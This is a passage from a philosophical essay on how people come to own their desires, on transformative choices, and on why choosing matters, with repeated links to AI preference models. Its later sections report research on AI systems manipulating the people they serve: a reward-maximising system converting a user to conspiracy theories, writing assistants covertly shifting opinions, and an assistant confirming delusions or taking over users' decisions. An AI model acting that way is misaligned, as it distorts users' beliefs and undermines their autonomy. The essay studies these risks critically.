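| She wants her desire to be honest to move her | A desire she rejects has beaten one she stands behind |
| She doesn't care which desire moves her | The stronger desire has won |
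| She wants her reluctance to move her, because her sister is unwell this week | She has acted on a desire she stands behind |

Her sister would hear the same silence in all three cases. A preference model trained only on what Ana says and does that Sunday couldn't distinguish the cases, though it might if the training data also included her account of how she felt about keeping quiet.

In *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988, first published 1987), Frankfurt explains identification in terms of decision. A decision can resolve two sorts of conflict. If Ana wants to see both a film and her sister on Saturday, she can rank the two desires and leave the lower one for another day. But if she wants to congratulate a colleague and also feels a spiteful urge to embarrass him, she can exclude the urge from her ranking altogether. Frankfurt holds that by making such a decision, a person makes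 one desire fully her own and to that extent constitutes herself. The decision doesn't create the desire, which she already had, and needn't make its object more valuable. Frankfurt had allowed in 1971 that people can form second-order volitions capriciously.

### Who endorses the endorsement?

Watson objects that a second-order volition is just another desire. If Ana's desire to be honest is hers because she wants it to move her, something must make that second want hers too. She might be a wanton about it, not caring whether it wins. Each higher-order desire would raise the same problem. Frankfurt had anticipated this in 1971 and replied that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question arises. Watson thinks this stops the series arbitrarily, unless commitment is something other than a higher-order desire. But then the commitment explains why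 the desire is Ana's, and she could commit herself directly to telling her sister, without forming any desires about her desires.

Frankfurt's later essay compares making a commitment with checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking it forever, but at some point he decides that further checking isn't worthwhile. This isn't arbitrary, because he has grounds for expecting the same answer again. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the comparison doesn't seem to fit inner conflict, where a person has to embrace one desire over another. A sum has a right answer before anyone adds it up. If Ana's conflict also has an answer before she decides, her decision looks more like a discovery. If it doesn't, she can't have the same grounds for stopping.

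In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt moved from decision to satisfaction. On this account, a desire is Ana's own if she endorses it and is satisfied with endorsing it, meaning that she has no active interest in changing her mind. Satisfaction isn't a further desire or decision, so the regress doesn't restart. But Ana can't make herself satisfied just by deciding to be. She might resolve on Friday to stand by her ambition and then spend the weekend wishing she hadn't. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, questions how far these additions solve the problem.

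Michael Bratman raised a different objection to the new account. Someone may have no interest in changing because she is depressed or exhausted. Frankfurt could answer that her satisfaction has to come from some understanding of her own condition, but then he needs to explain which kinds of understanding count. Watson's example of the citizens in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, who are conditioned from birth, is harder to answer. They may understand their second-order volitions well and be perfectly satisfied with them, but it seems wrong to say that they have made those volitions their own.

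Watson's own account starts with a person's values, the principles and aims she would say define a good life if she were calm and honest with herself. He describes someone who feels guilty at the thought of moving away from her family, although she doesn't think she ought to stay. The guilt comes from her upbringing and conflicts with her values. If Ana is like this, her reluctance is weak evidence of which life she values more. Watson adds that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others, so she can't reject them all at once. This ends the regress without a special act of commitment, but only because many of her values were in place before she made the choice.

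### Becoming one agent

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, argues that choosing creates the agent as well as making some of her desires her own. An early version of this idea appears in her essay *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, which holds that a person's unity is practical. However many things a person wants to do, she will do only one of them, so she has to resolve the conflicts among her desires. Korsgaard (2009) develops this idea into an argument in *Self-constitution*.

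1. An action needs an author. When a doctor taps Ana's knee and her leg jerks, something in her body moved it. When she walks out of the surgery, she does it herself.
2. Ana is aware of her desires, and can ask whether to act on them.
3. If the strongest desire simply won, the resulting movement would come from that desire and not from Ana as a whole.
4. To be the author of what she does, she must decide as someone distinct from her desires. She does this by following a principle about which considerations count as reasons.
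5. The principle must apply beyond the present case. If she backed each desire only for this one occasion, nothing would distinguish her from the series of desires she acted on.
6. So by choosing on principle, she unifies herself into an agent who can be the author of her actions.

Korsgaard, borrowing from Plato, compares a person to a city. A city can declare war only if it has a constitution that settles whose decision counts as the city's. Without one, some citizens may attack their neighbours, but the city hasn't gone to war. In the same way, Ana may have desires for different things, but she needs a procedure for turning one of those desires into her decision.

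The principle doesn't have to list every exception in advance. Ana may accept that she should help her family when they need her, and later refuse to lend money to a cousin who gambles. Korsgaard asks only that Ana either point to a relevant difference or revise the principle. Korsgaard calls such principles provisionally universal.

The idea that Ana makes herself may seem paradoxical, since she would already have to exist to do the making. Korsgaard compares her with a giraffe, which stays alive as a giraffe by eating, digesting and repairing its tissues. Being a giraffe consists partly in doing these things, so the giraffe doesn't have to exist before it starts doing them. Being a person likewise consists partly in continually unifying oneself. The comparison removes the suggestion that an agent comes from nothing, but it doesn't show that principles are what unify her.

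The fifth step is the most doubtful, and Garnett (2011) raises concerns about it in *Practical reason and the unity of agency*. Korsgaard supports it with the story of Jeremy, a student who sits down to prepare for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, then enters a shop to look for a book he saw in the window. Before he finds it, he meets a friend and follows him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having a drink and feels too ill to study. Jeremy always does what he wants at the time, but he never finishes anything.

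Jeremy's evening shows why a person needs some consistency to carry out a project, but not that he failed to act. He went into the shop because he wanted to see the book, and he could have walked past. Korsgaard can answer that unity comes in degrees, and that Jeremy is less fully the author of his evening than someone who had stayed at her desk. That seems right, but it weakens the conclusion. If Ana is already fairly unified when she starts thinking about the job, her choice may extend or repair the agent she is without creating her.

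### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard goes on to argue that only Kant's moral law can unify a person completely, so anyone who acts at all is subject to it. David Enoch attacks this kind of argument in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Even if nobody counts as an agent unless she aims to constitute herself, Enoch argues, a sceptic could be happy to be a shmagent, who is very like an agent but lacks this aim. The sceptic could then ask why she should be an agent instead. Similarly, nobody counts as playing chess properly unless she tries to checkmate her opponent, but that gives her a reason to try only if she has a reason to play chess.

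The usual reply is that people can't quit being agents the way they can quit a game of chess. Korsgaard says that human beings are condemned to choice and action, echoing Sartre's remark that they are condemned to be free. Luca Ferrero adds that someone who asks whether to be an agent is already deliberating, and so already exercising agency. Enoch answers that being unable to quit a game doesn't give anyone a reason to win it. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess may have no reason of his own to try for checkmate.

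Matthew Silverstein replies that the sceptic's question has no good interpretation. If she asks it as an agent, she is already subject to the standards she wants someone to justify. If she tries to ask it from outside agency, nothing could count as a reason for her, so she can't reasonably demand one. This reply is strong for anyone who thinks reasons depend on agency. But Enoch holds that some reasons don't depend on what agency consists in, and a sceptic who agrees with him can still ask whether those reasons favour being an agent.

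The shmagency objection concerns whether self-constitution gives people reasons. Even if the objection succeeds, Ana might still become a more unified agent by choosing on principle. But the two issues may be hard to separate. In a doctoral thesis, Berdini concentrates on Korsgaard's account of what agency is, and argues that this account already contains the crucial step towards norms.

### What choosing adds and what the past can settle

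Of these philosophers, Sartre alone holds that choosing creates value where there was none. Taylor thinks that people can choose between values but can't create them by choosing. Frankfurt thinks that by deciding, Ana makes a desire she already has her own in a way it wasn't before. Korsgaard is closer to Sartre in that she thinks a desire doesn't give Ana a reason until one of Ana's principles makes it a reason. But she also thinks that some principles can't unify an agent.

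| Account | What Ana's past could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sartre | What she has made of herself so far | What her past means for this choice |
| Taylor | That some descriptions of what matters to her are false | Whether a better description would change her view |
| Frankfurt, on decision | Which desires she has had, and which she has stood behind | Which desire she will make her own now |
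| Frankfurt, on satisfaction | Whether she has been at ease with a desire | Whether she will still be at ease with it after deciding |
| Korsgaard | Which principles fit her past choices | Which principle she will act on now |

Sartre illustrates his view of the past with the story of a Jesuit he met in a prison camp. The man had grown up poor, suffered an unhappy love affair and failed a military examination, and he took these setbacks as a sign that God wanted him for the religious life. Sartre remarks that he could equally have concluded that he should become a carpenter or a revolutionary. Taylor could agree that the setbacks were open to more than one interpretation but deny that every interpretation was equally faithful. If the man had never cared about justice or politics, it would have been strange to conclude that he should become a revolutionary. Taylor seems right about this, so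 a detailed record of a person's life could rule out many interpretations and still leave more than one.

On Frankfurt's later view, Ana's past can reveal more about which desires are her own. If a decision makes a desire hers, nobody can find out which desire that is before she decides, though they may predict it. But if being satisfied with a desire is enough to make it hers, she might already be satisfied with wanting to stay near her sister, and a friend might notice before she does. Much of her deliberation could then consist of finding out which desire is already hers, as on the evidential view.

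Korsgaard's view leaves more for Ana to decide. She has visited her sister every Sunday for six years. Those visits fit equally well with a principle of helping family whenever they need her and with a principle of helping them only when it requires little sacrifice. Until now, both principles have required the same things of her.

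## Choices and advisers that change what a person wants

Whichever principle Ana acts on, she will judge the result later, when she may have changed. Some decisions themselves cause that change. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about these decisions, and its best-known example is whether to have a first child.

### Valuing a life one can't imagine

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like without having it. Someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, can't learn its taste from a description. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what a person most cares about. Eating durian won't do that, but Paul argues that having a child is usually transformative in both ways.

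Suppose Ana, who has no children, is trying to decide whether to have one.

1. To decide rationally in the ordinary way, Ana imagines what each life would be like for her, puts a value on each, and chooses the better one.
2. The value of life with a child depends heavily on what it would be like for her.
3. She can't know what it would be like until she has a child.
4. So she can't put a value on that life, or compare it with life without a child.
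5. Having a child may also change what she values. Even if she could predict how she would feel, she would have to decide whether to judge by her present values or by the ones she would acquire.

Many critics reply that Ana can learn enough from parents and surveys. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn from testimony how good an experience is likely to be, even if they can't learn what it is like. Richard Pettigrew suggests treating the unknown value as one more uncertainty. If 70% of people like Ana rate parenthood at 8 out of 10 and the rest rate it at 3, the expected value of parenthood is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. If she rates a life without children at 6, she has a reason to prefer parenthood, whether or not she can imagine it.

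Paul answers that averages describe other people, and that Ana would give up something important if she let statistics replace her own view of her future. A good enough preference model would meet the first objection by making a forecast for Ana in particular. The second depends on how much it matters that people decide from their own point of view. The statistical reply therefore seems to succeed against the fourth step, but it does not address the fifth, because the high ratings come from people whose values parenthood has already changed.

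Harman has also shown why later satisfaction can be a poor guide to which choice is better. The parents of a deaf baby might reason that if they refuse a cochlear implant, they will later be glad they did, because they will love the particular person their child has become. They may be right, but the implant could still have been the better choice.

### Leaps and gradual changes

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who with Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing, discussed similar cases in "Big Decisions" (2006). A big decision, in her sense, changes a person's core and can't be undone. The person making it knows this, and the option she rejected continues to trouble her. Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who put off having children because his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. His old self would have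 been dismayed, and Ullmann-Margalit doubts that there is a neutral standard for deciding between the old self and the new one.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that this picture makes the change too sudden. People often work for years to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. In one of Callard's examples, a student takes a music appreciation class to learn to love classical music. She can't yet say exactly what is good about it, and may have to bribe herself with chocolate to keep listening. She needs the class because she doesn't already love the music, but she would have no reason to enrol if she had no sense of its value. Callard calls her reason proleptic, meaning that it rests partly on what she cares about now and partly on a value she expects to understand later.

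Ana could approach parenthood in this way by spending weekends looking after her sister's baby. She would learn only some of what it is like to be a parent, but she would no longer have to switch from one set of values to another all at once. Callard's account requires her to trust that there is something worth learning to value. A recruit to a cult might also believe that he is gradually learning to see what his teachers see, so a person's sense of progress can't be the only test of whether the new values are worth learning.

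Aspiration also makes past choices misleading. On most evenings, the music student would choose pop if she followed her current tastes. A preference model that learned from those choices would play her pop, and could end her attempt to change by satisfying the tastes she was trying to outgrow.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person at different times somewhat like a group making a joint decision. Each self has its own utilities, and the person should choose the option with the highest weighted average of them. Suppose that at 25 Ana was firmly against having children, and that she is slightly against it now. Whatever she decides, she will probably adapt to it, so her future self rates only the life she is living by then.

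| | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at 25 | 2 | 8 |
| Ana now | 5 | 6 |
| Ana in ten years | 9 | 7 |

If Ana's past, present and future selves get weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, life with a child scores 5.2 and life without one scores 6.6. If the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the scores are 7.5 and 6.9, so Ana should have a child. If her past self gets no weight, having a child scores higher once her future self gets more than a third of the weight.

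Pettigrew argues that past selves deserve some weight, even though they no longer exist, because a person can owe something to those whose sacrifices she benefits from. If Ana went without holidays in her twenties to save for a life of travel, perhaps she shouldn't spend the money without considering what she saved it for. Averaging the ratings also requires a shared scale, so that a 9 from a future parent means as much as a 9 from a 25-year-old. Comparing ratings from different selves is difficult in much the same way as comparing how strongly two different people want things.

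Even if a preference model predicted every number in the table correctly, those predictions would not determine which life to recommend. The model could also be used to predict how much weight Ana would give each of her past, present and future selves, but her answer may change over time. She may favour her present self now, then think in ten years that her younger selves deserved less say. Following either answer would let one self decide how much all the others count.

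### When the adviser causes the change

An adviser can also change the preferences that a person will later use to judge the advice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning, which has one fixed reward function, to cover this. In the extended model, a person has a changing cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. An AI system's actions can change both the world and the person's cognitive state, so she may rate the same event differently before and after the change.

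In one example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three exposures add up to 100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it can plan at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of cases, that changing a person is the best policy for a system that plans far enough ahead if the changed person would give higher ratings on average, in the long run, than the unchanged person ever could.

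They compare eight objectives that designers could give an AI system.

| Whose ratings the system tries to satisfy | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob, because believers give high ratings |
| The person's at the end | The system can change him in any way he ends up endorsing |
| The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one even if he begins to have doubts |
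| Those he would have had over time without the system | The system can't help him develop better values than he would have had anyway, and may still influence him badly |
| The person's at each moment, without altering how his preferences develop | The system can't cause welcome changes, and may have to do nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | The system may still offer clickbait, which pleases him now and disappoints him later |
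| Those of one version of him, selected as the right one | Someone has to select the version |
| Those of every version he could become, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | One version's objection can rule out a change that all the others would welcome |

A system that satisfies a person's original preferences can still change him. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition would push him into poetry, and once he became a poet he would hate it. The system would keep encouraging him anyway, because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

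Unlike the others, the selected-version objective works well if the designers select well. But they can't use the mathematics to decide which version to select. Suppose the system encourages Bob to exercise instead of showing him conspiracy theories. He hates exercising at first but later wouldn't give it up. The numbers could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy-theory case, yet most people would approve of this influence and object to the other.

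Pettigrew's weights don't remove the problem either. Suppose the original Bob would rate every exposure at −100, including those after his conversion, while the converted Bob rates the later ones at 100. If the converted Bob's ratings get 60% of the weight, each later exposure is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, and more than five will outweigh the first. If his ratings get 40%, each later exposure is worth −20, and the system should leave Bob alone. Whether converting Bob counts as helping him therefore depends on the choice of weights, which his ratings don't determine.

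These examples show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would. In them, the system also knows all of the person's possible reward functions and how its actions would change them. Carroll and colleagues point out that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because better knowledge of people's preferences wouldn't remove the difficulty. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help each other acceptably without a theory of which self should count.

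### Setting limits on how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran argue that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, so designers should regulate how they do it. They propose that a system should try to increase a person's well-being over time within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
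- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, she should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

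Bob's case shows why one constraint wouldn't be enough. As a contented believer, he would endorse his conversion, so it would pass the reflective endorsement test. Epistemic integrity would rule it out because his new preferences depend on false beliefs. This test can separate conspiracy theories from exercise, which Bob's ratings can't do. But it wouldn't rule out an assistant gradually leading Ana to care more about her career and less about her family, since she need not have made any factual mistake.

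The formula for bounded influence also penalises changes for lasting. At each step, it measures the gap between the preferences a person has with the system and those she would have had under some baseline, and it limits both the size of each gap and the sum of them all. Suppose an assistant gives Ana a lasting interest in running, which counts as a gap of 0.4 every week, and the limit on the sum is 3. She will exceed it in the eighth week, even though her preferences haven't moved since the first. Kanwal and Tran say the maximum gap limits the speed of change, but it only limits how far her preferences can be from the baseline, and they could move that far in a single week.

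Such flaws are probably fixable, and Kanwal and Tran present the formulas as a sketch. They haven't tested the constraints on people or built a system that follows them. They also leave open how to measure inner conflict and regret, how strict the limits should be, and what baseline to compare a system against. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor. They accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

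### Steering a choice or changing a preference

An assistant can steer Ana's choice without changing her preferences. If it shows her only three flats, she may take one she would have rejected had she seen the full list, even though her ranking of the flats hasn't changed. If the assistant has instead convinced her that a garden matters more than a short commute, her choice may change even when she sees the full list. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to remove the assistant, restore the missing options and information, and ask her to choose again.

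*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a subtle kind of steering in which people writing with an opinionated AI assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but chose from the ideas it offered. The study compares this to how news organisations influence which issues the public considers important. It wasn't designed to establish cause and effect.

Experiments suggest that writing assistants can also change opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both the opinions they expressed in the post, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

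Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People's opinions moved towards the assistant's position, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words, so people coming to believe what they had let the assistant write can't fully explain it.

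Query theory offers another explanation, since the suggestions may have brought one side's arguments to mind first. But this is unlikely to fully explain the result, because the assistant had a stronger effect than a fixed list of similar arguments. The surveys came soon after the writing, so they don't show whether the new opinions lasted. The results are also only indirect evidence about decisions like Ana's, because having an opinion about the death penalty is different from ranking options in one's own life.

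Warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, where people classified items with the help of an AI system that made systematic errors. In two experiments, people who received a warning followed fewer of the AI's bad recommendations. In a third, the warning didn't help while they were using the system, but it made them less likely to repeat the AI's errors when they later worked alone. Perhaps warnings help more when people can check an answer than when they are forming an opinion.

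### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where the two lead researchers worked. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models rate each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, on a scale from none to severe. They also looked for signs that a distortion had happened.

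| | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

The problems were more common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. These figures are rough. The researchers report that over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

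The signs of distorted action mostly look like steering. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". They could regret the message because they still had the values it went against. If Claude had changed those values, they would probably have felt no regret, and the study would have found no sign of the change. The table shows no distorted value judgements, but that is very weak evidence that Claude didn't change anyone's values, and Sharma and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from it.

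Their definition of distortion also depends on what values are. They count a value judgement as distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's own values, which they think each person must discover for herself. This fits the evidential view. If Ana partly makes her values by choosing, there may be no earlier value to check her new one against, so researchers would instead have to judge how the assistant influenced her.

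The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was lower than average when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements. It was not lower when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because most of those users still believed what Claude had told them.

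A developer who trained an assistant on such ratings might therefore reward it for taking over people's judgements. To test this, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, for instance by asking what the user should do. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and picked the best with one of Anthropic's preference models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking from more replies barely changed how likely Claude was to take over the user's judgement.

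## Outcomes valued differently depending on who chose

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen uses the example of a garden party to show that people may care who does the choosing as well as what they end up with. A guest notices the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host insisted that she sit in it, but when the host leaves the seating to her, she takes a worse one because she doesn't want to be the person who took the best chair.

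Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is the bare result, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes how the result came about. A guest sitting in the best chair is a single culmination outcome, but it can be part of two comprehensive outcomes, because the host may have put her there or she may have helped herself. She ranks being given the best chair first, taking an ordinary chair second and taking the best chair last. This single ranking explains why she accepts the best chair when the host offers it but doesn't take it herself.

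Sen's other guest, who avoids the largest apple on the plate, chooses differently depending on which fruit is available. In this example, the guest values the same chair differently depending on who chooses it. Someone who recorded her choices at a dozen parties might wrongly conclude that she dislikes comfort, and a preference model trained on that record would recommend giving her a hard seat at the next one.

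If Ana told an AI agent to reserve the best chair for her at a party, the other guests would probably think she had taken it herself. If the host chose the chair for her, she would avoid that judgment because the host isn't acting on her orders. So delegating a choice doesn't always give a person the benefit of not having chosen.

### Three reasons to want a choice

Sen's guest would rather not choose, but people usually want a say in what happens to them. The moral philosopher Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, gives three reasons why. One is instrumental, since choosing often helps people get what they will enjoy. People who order from a menu usually enjoy what they get, because their reaction to the menu is a good guide to what they will like. When they don't know the cuisine, their reaction is a worse guide, and they may do better to let a friend order.

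Choices can also have what Scanlon came to call representative value ("demonstrative" in the lectures). He wants to pick the pictures for his own walls and write his own lectures so that they come from his own taste and thought, even if an art expert or a talented graduate student would do it better. His third reason for valuing choice is symbolic. Where adults normally decide something for themselves, a person who isn't allowed to may reasonably feel that others think her incompetent.

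| Value of choosing | Example | Could a perfect predictor supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Ana orders dinner and gets a dish she enjoys | Yes, if it predicts what she will enjoy |
| Representative | Ana picks an anniversary present for her partner | It could supply the same present, but not her having thought of it |
| Symbolic | Ana's parents let her choose her own career, as other parents do | Not by predicting, though she may lose nothing if she hands over the choice freely |

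Representative value is the hardest to classify. If Ana only wants her living room to suit her taste, a model that has learned her taste could furnish it. But her partner might be disappointed to learn that a model had picked his present, even if Ana would have picked the same one, because he had imagined her spending an afternoon thinking about what he would like.

A choice can have symbolic value even for a person who does not want to make it. A patient may not care which of two very similar antibiotics she takes and may happily leave the decision to her doctor, yet still want the doctor to ask. *The concise argument*, an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, introduces a paper by Tom Walker that develops Scanlon's idea of symbolic value for health care.

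A choice in name only may provide none of these benefits. Scanlon, in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, imagines someone rushing to meet a deadline who is interrupted by a software update and clicks "Agree" without reading the terms. Her click doesn't help her get terms she wants, and it expresses nothing about her except that she is in a hurry. If Ana's preference model filled in the acceptance letter and she hurriedly clicked "Send" without reading it, she would formally have chosen the job but gained little of what Scanlon thinks makes choosing valuable.

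### Procedural utility

The economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer brought similar ideas into economics in *Introducing Procedural Utility* (2004). Procedural utility is the value people place on how an outcome came about, including who decided, apart from the outcome itself. Frey and his colleagues define it as the well-being people gain from living and acting under institutionalised processes that support a positive sense of self by meeting needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others.

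Frey and Stutzer compared citizens and foreign residents in Switzerland, where citizens in some cantons can vote directly on many more policies than citizens in others. Foreign residents live under the same policies but can't vote on them. Citizens were more satisfied with their lives in cantons with stronger voting rights, and the difference between cantons was smaller for foreigners. Frey and Stutzer attribute citizens' extra satisfaction to being able to take part.

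Another possible explanation is that voters choose policies that suit them, which would also give citizens better outcomes. Even if the extra satisfaction is procedural, it comes from having a say, since a single vote almost never decides a referendum. Ana's decision about the job is different because she alone makes it.

### Paying to keep a decision

Laboratory experiments can separate procedures from outcomes more cleanly. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz put people in charge of a project that they could run themselves or hand over to a partner. Whoever ran it chose between versions of the project and decided how much effort to pay for, and more effort meant a higher chance of success. Each person initially in charge also stated the minimum effort she would require from the partner to hand over control. At that level, she should be indifferent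 between keeping control and giving it up.

Each of these two plans is equivalent to a lottery with known chances and known payments to both people. Later in the experiment, people said how much money they considered as good as each lottery, with no control at stake. Suppose someone values the lottery from handing over control at £14 and the lottery from keeping it at £12. She had treated the two plans as equally good when one left her in charge, so being in charge must have been worth about £2 to her. On average, people valued the lotteries from handing over control about 17% more than those from keeping it, as in this example.

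Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked people to bet either that they would answer one quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. Based on their own estimates of the chances, participants would have maximised their expected winnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of her expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

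Owens, Grossman and Fackler describe the procedure in detail in an earlier draft, *The Control Premium* (2012). People looked at each logic question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer before they knew bets would follow. They then made ten choices between bets that paid $20, seeing only the estimates they had given.

| | Bet on themselves | Would have done so if they always took the likelier bet | Gap |
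|---|---|---|---|
| All 813 choices | 59.9% | 56.3% | 3.6 points |
| 234 choices with estimates within 10 points of each other | 65.8% | 53.8% | 12.0 points |

People seem to have placed a limited value on control. On the higher of two estimates, the average person would give up as much as 6 percentage points of her chance of winning to bet on herself. For example, she would take a 50% chance on her own answer over a 55% chance on her partner's, but not over a 60% chance. With a $20 prize, 6 points are worth about $1.20.

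That estimate counts some people as paying for control even though they never took the bet they thought less likely to win. Counting them as indifferent lowers it to 3 points, or about 60 cents. On this stricter count, 18 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule paid for control, 6 paid to avoid it and 45 did neither. A preference for control is therefore far from universal, at least when it costs money. Still, when people had rated two questions as equally likely to be answered correctly, most bet on themselves.

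The gap in the draft's table is less than half the 8.5 points in the published summary. In the draft, 64.9% is the rate for a separate group of 22 people, who saw the questions when they bet but never estimated any chances. The published comparison may therefore combine one group's beliefs with another group's bets. Owens and colleagues suggest that the reminders in the main experiment discouraged people from acting on a preference for control, because they could see exactly how much they were giving up. But people who never estimated their chances may also have judged them differently when they bet.

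Bets on a quiz also don't quite test the value of choosing, because someone who bets on her partner has made a choice too, just as Ana does when she hires an accountant. Owens and colleagues measured how much people want their payment to depend on their own performance. Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot came closer to testing the value of choosing in *The intrinsic value of choice* (2017). They let people make a series of simple choices themselves or delegate them, sometimes with money to win and sometimes with money to lose. People kept more of the choices than they should have if they had cared only about money, and they seemed to know they were doing so.

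### Confidence, luck and interference

The most obvious rival explanation is overconfidence. People who overestimate their ability at a task will delegate too little, even if they place no value on control. Another is what the psychologist Ellen Langer called the illusion of control, in which people expect better luck when they are personally involved, such as when they pick their own lottery ticket. Both are mistakes about the chances, whereas a control premium is a preference that someone can have while judging the chances correctly.

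| Experiment | How it deals with overconfidence | Whether an illusion of control could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | People know how effort affects the chance of success | Yes, if people privately expect to beat the stated chances |
| Owens and colleagues | People estimate the chances before they bet | Only if it affects their bets and not their estimates |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | They ask people how well they expect to do and allow for it | Only if it affects their choices and not their expectations |

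Overconfidence explains much of the behaviour in the quiz experiment. Each question was equally likely to be a person's own or her partner's, so people with accurate beliefs would have bet on themselves half the time. In the draft's main experiment, overconfident estimates account for 6.3 points of the 9.9-point excess, and the preference for control accounts for the rest, roughly a third.

That division assumes that people report their beliefs accurately. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* points out that someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of doing well on a test may still prefer a bet on herself to a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. Owens and colleagues elicited estimates with a method that rewards people for stating the lottery odds they would find as attractive as a bet on themselves. A person who likes betting on herself would be tempted to state 70%, and the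 researchers would record her liking for control as overconfidence. If this happened often, the true premium is larger than they estimated.

People might also avoid betting on a partner because they know less about the partner than about themselves. Owens and colleagues tested this by giving some people more information, including their partner's score on a practice quiz. In the best-informed group, the overall gap shrank to just 0.4 points, but the average price people would pay for control went up. The two measures conflicted mostly because a few people repeatedly bet on their partners at a cost. The group had only 26 people, so the results don't show whether uncertainty about the partner matters.

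Another explanation is that people care who decides but don't value deciding itself. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes work by Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel, who found that people prefer others not to affect their payoffs. Someone with this preference might be as happy with a coin toss as with her own decision, because nobody else makes the choice in either case. Whether she would object to an AI agent choosing for her would then depend on whether she thought of it as another person interfering or as more like the coin.

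### Delegating to algorithms

People are often reluctant to rely on algorithms, even ones that predict better than they do. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people become much more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. In one experiment, people forecast students' test scores and could choose to base their payment on a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own. About a third chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could change them a little. In a later experiment, how much people could adjust the forecasts made little difference.

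This looks like a preference for authorship, because a tiny adjustment can't make a forecast much more accurate. But people may also have wanted to be able to correct an obviously bad forecast, which would be an instrumental reason. The limit on adjustments had only a small effect, which fits authorship better, since a larger allowance would let people correct bigger errors.

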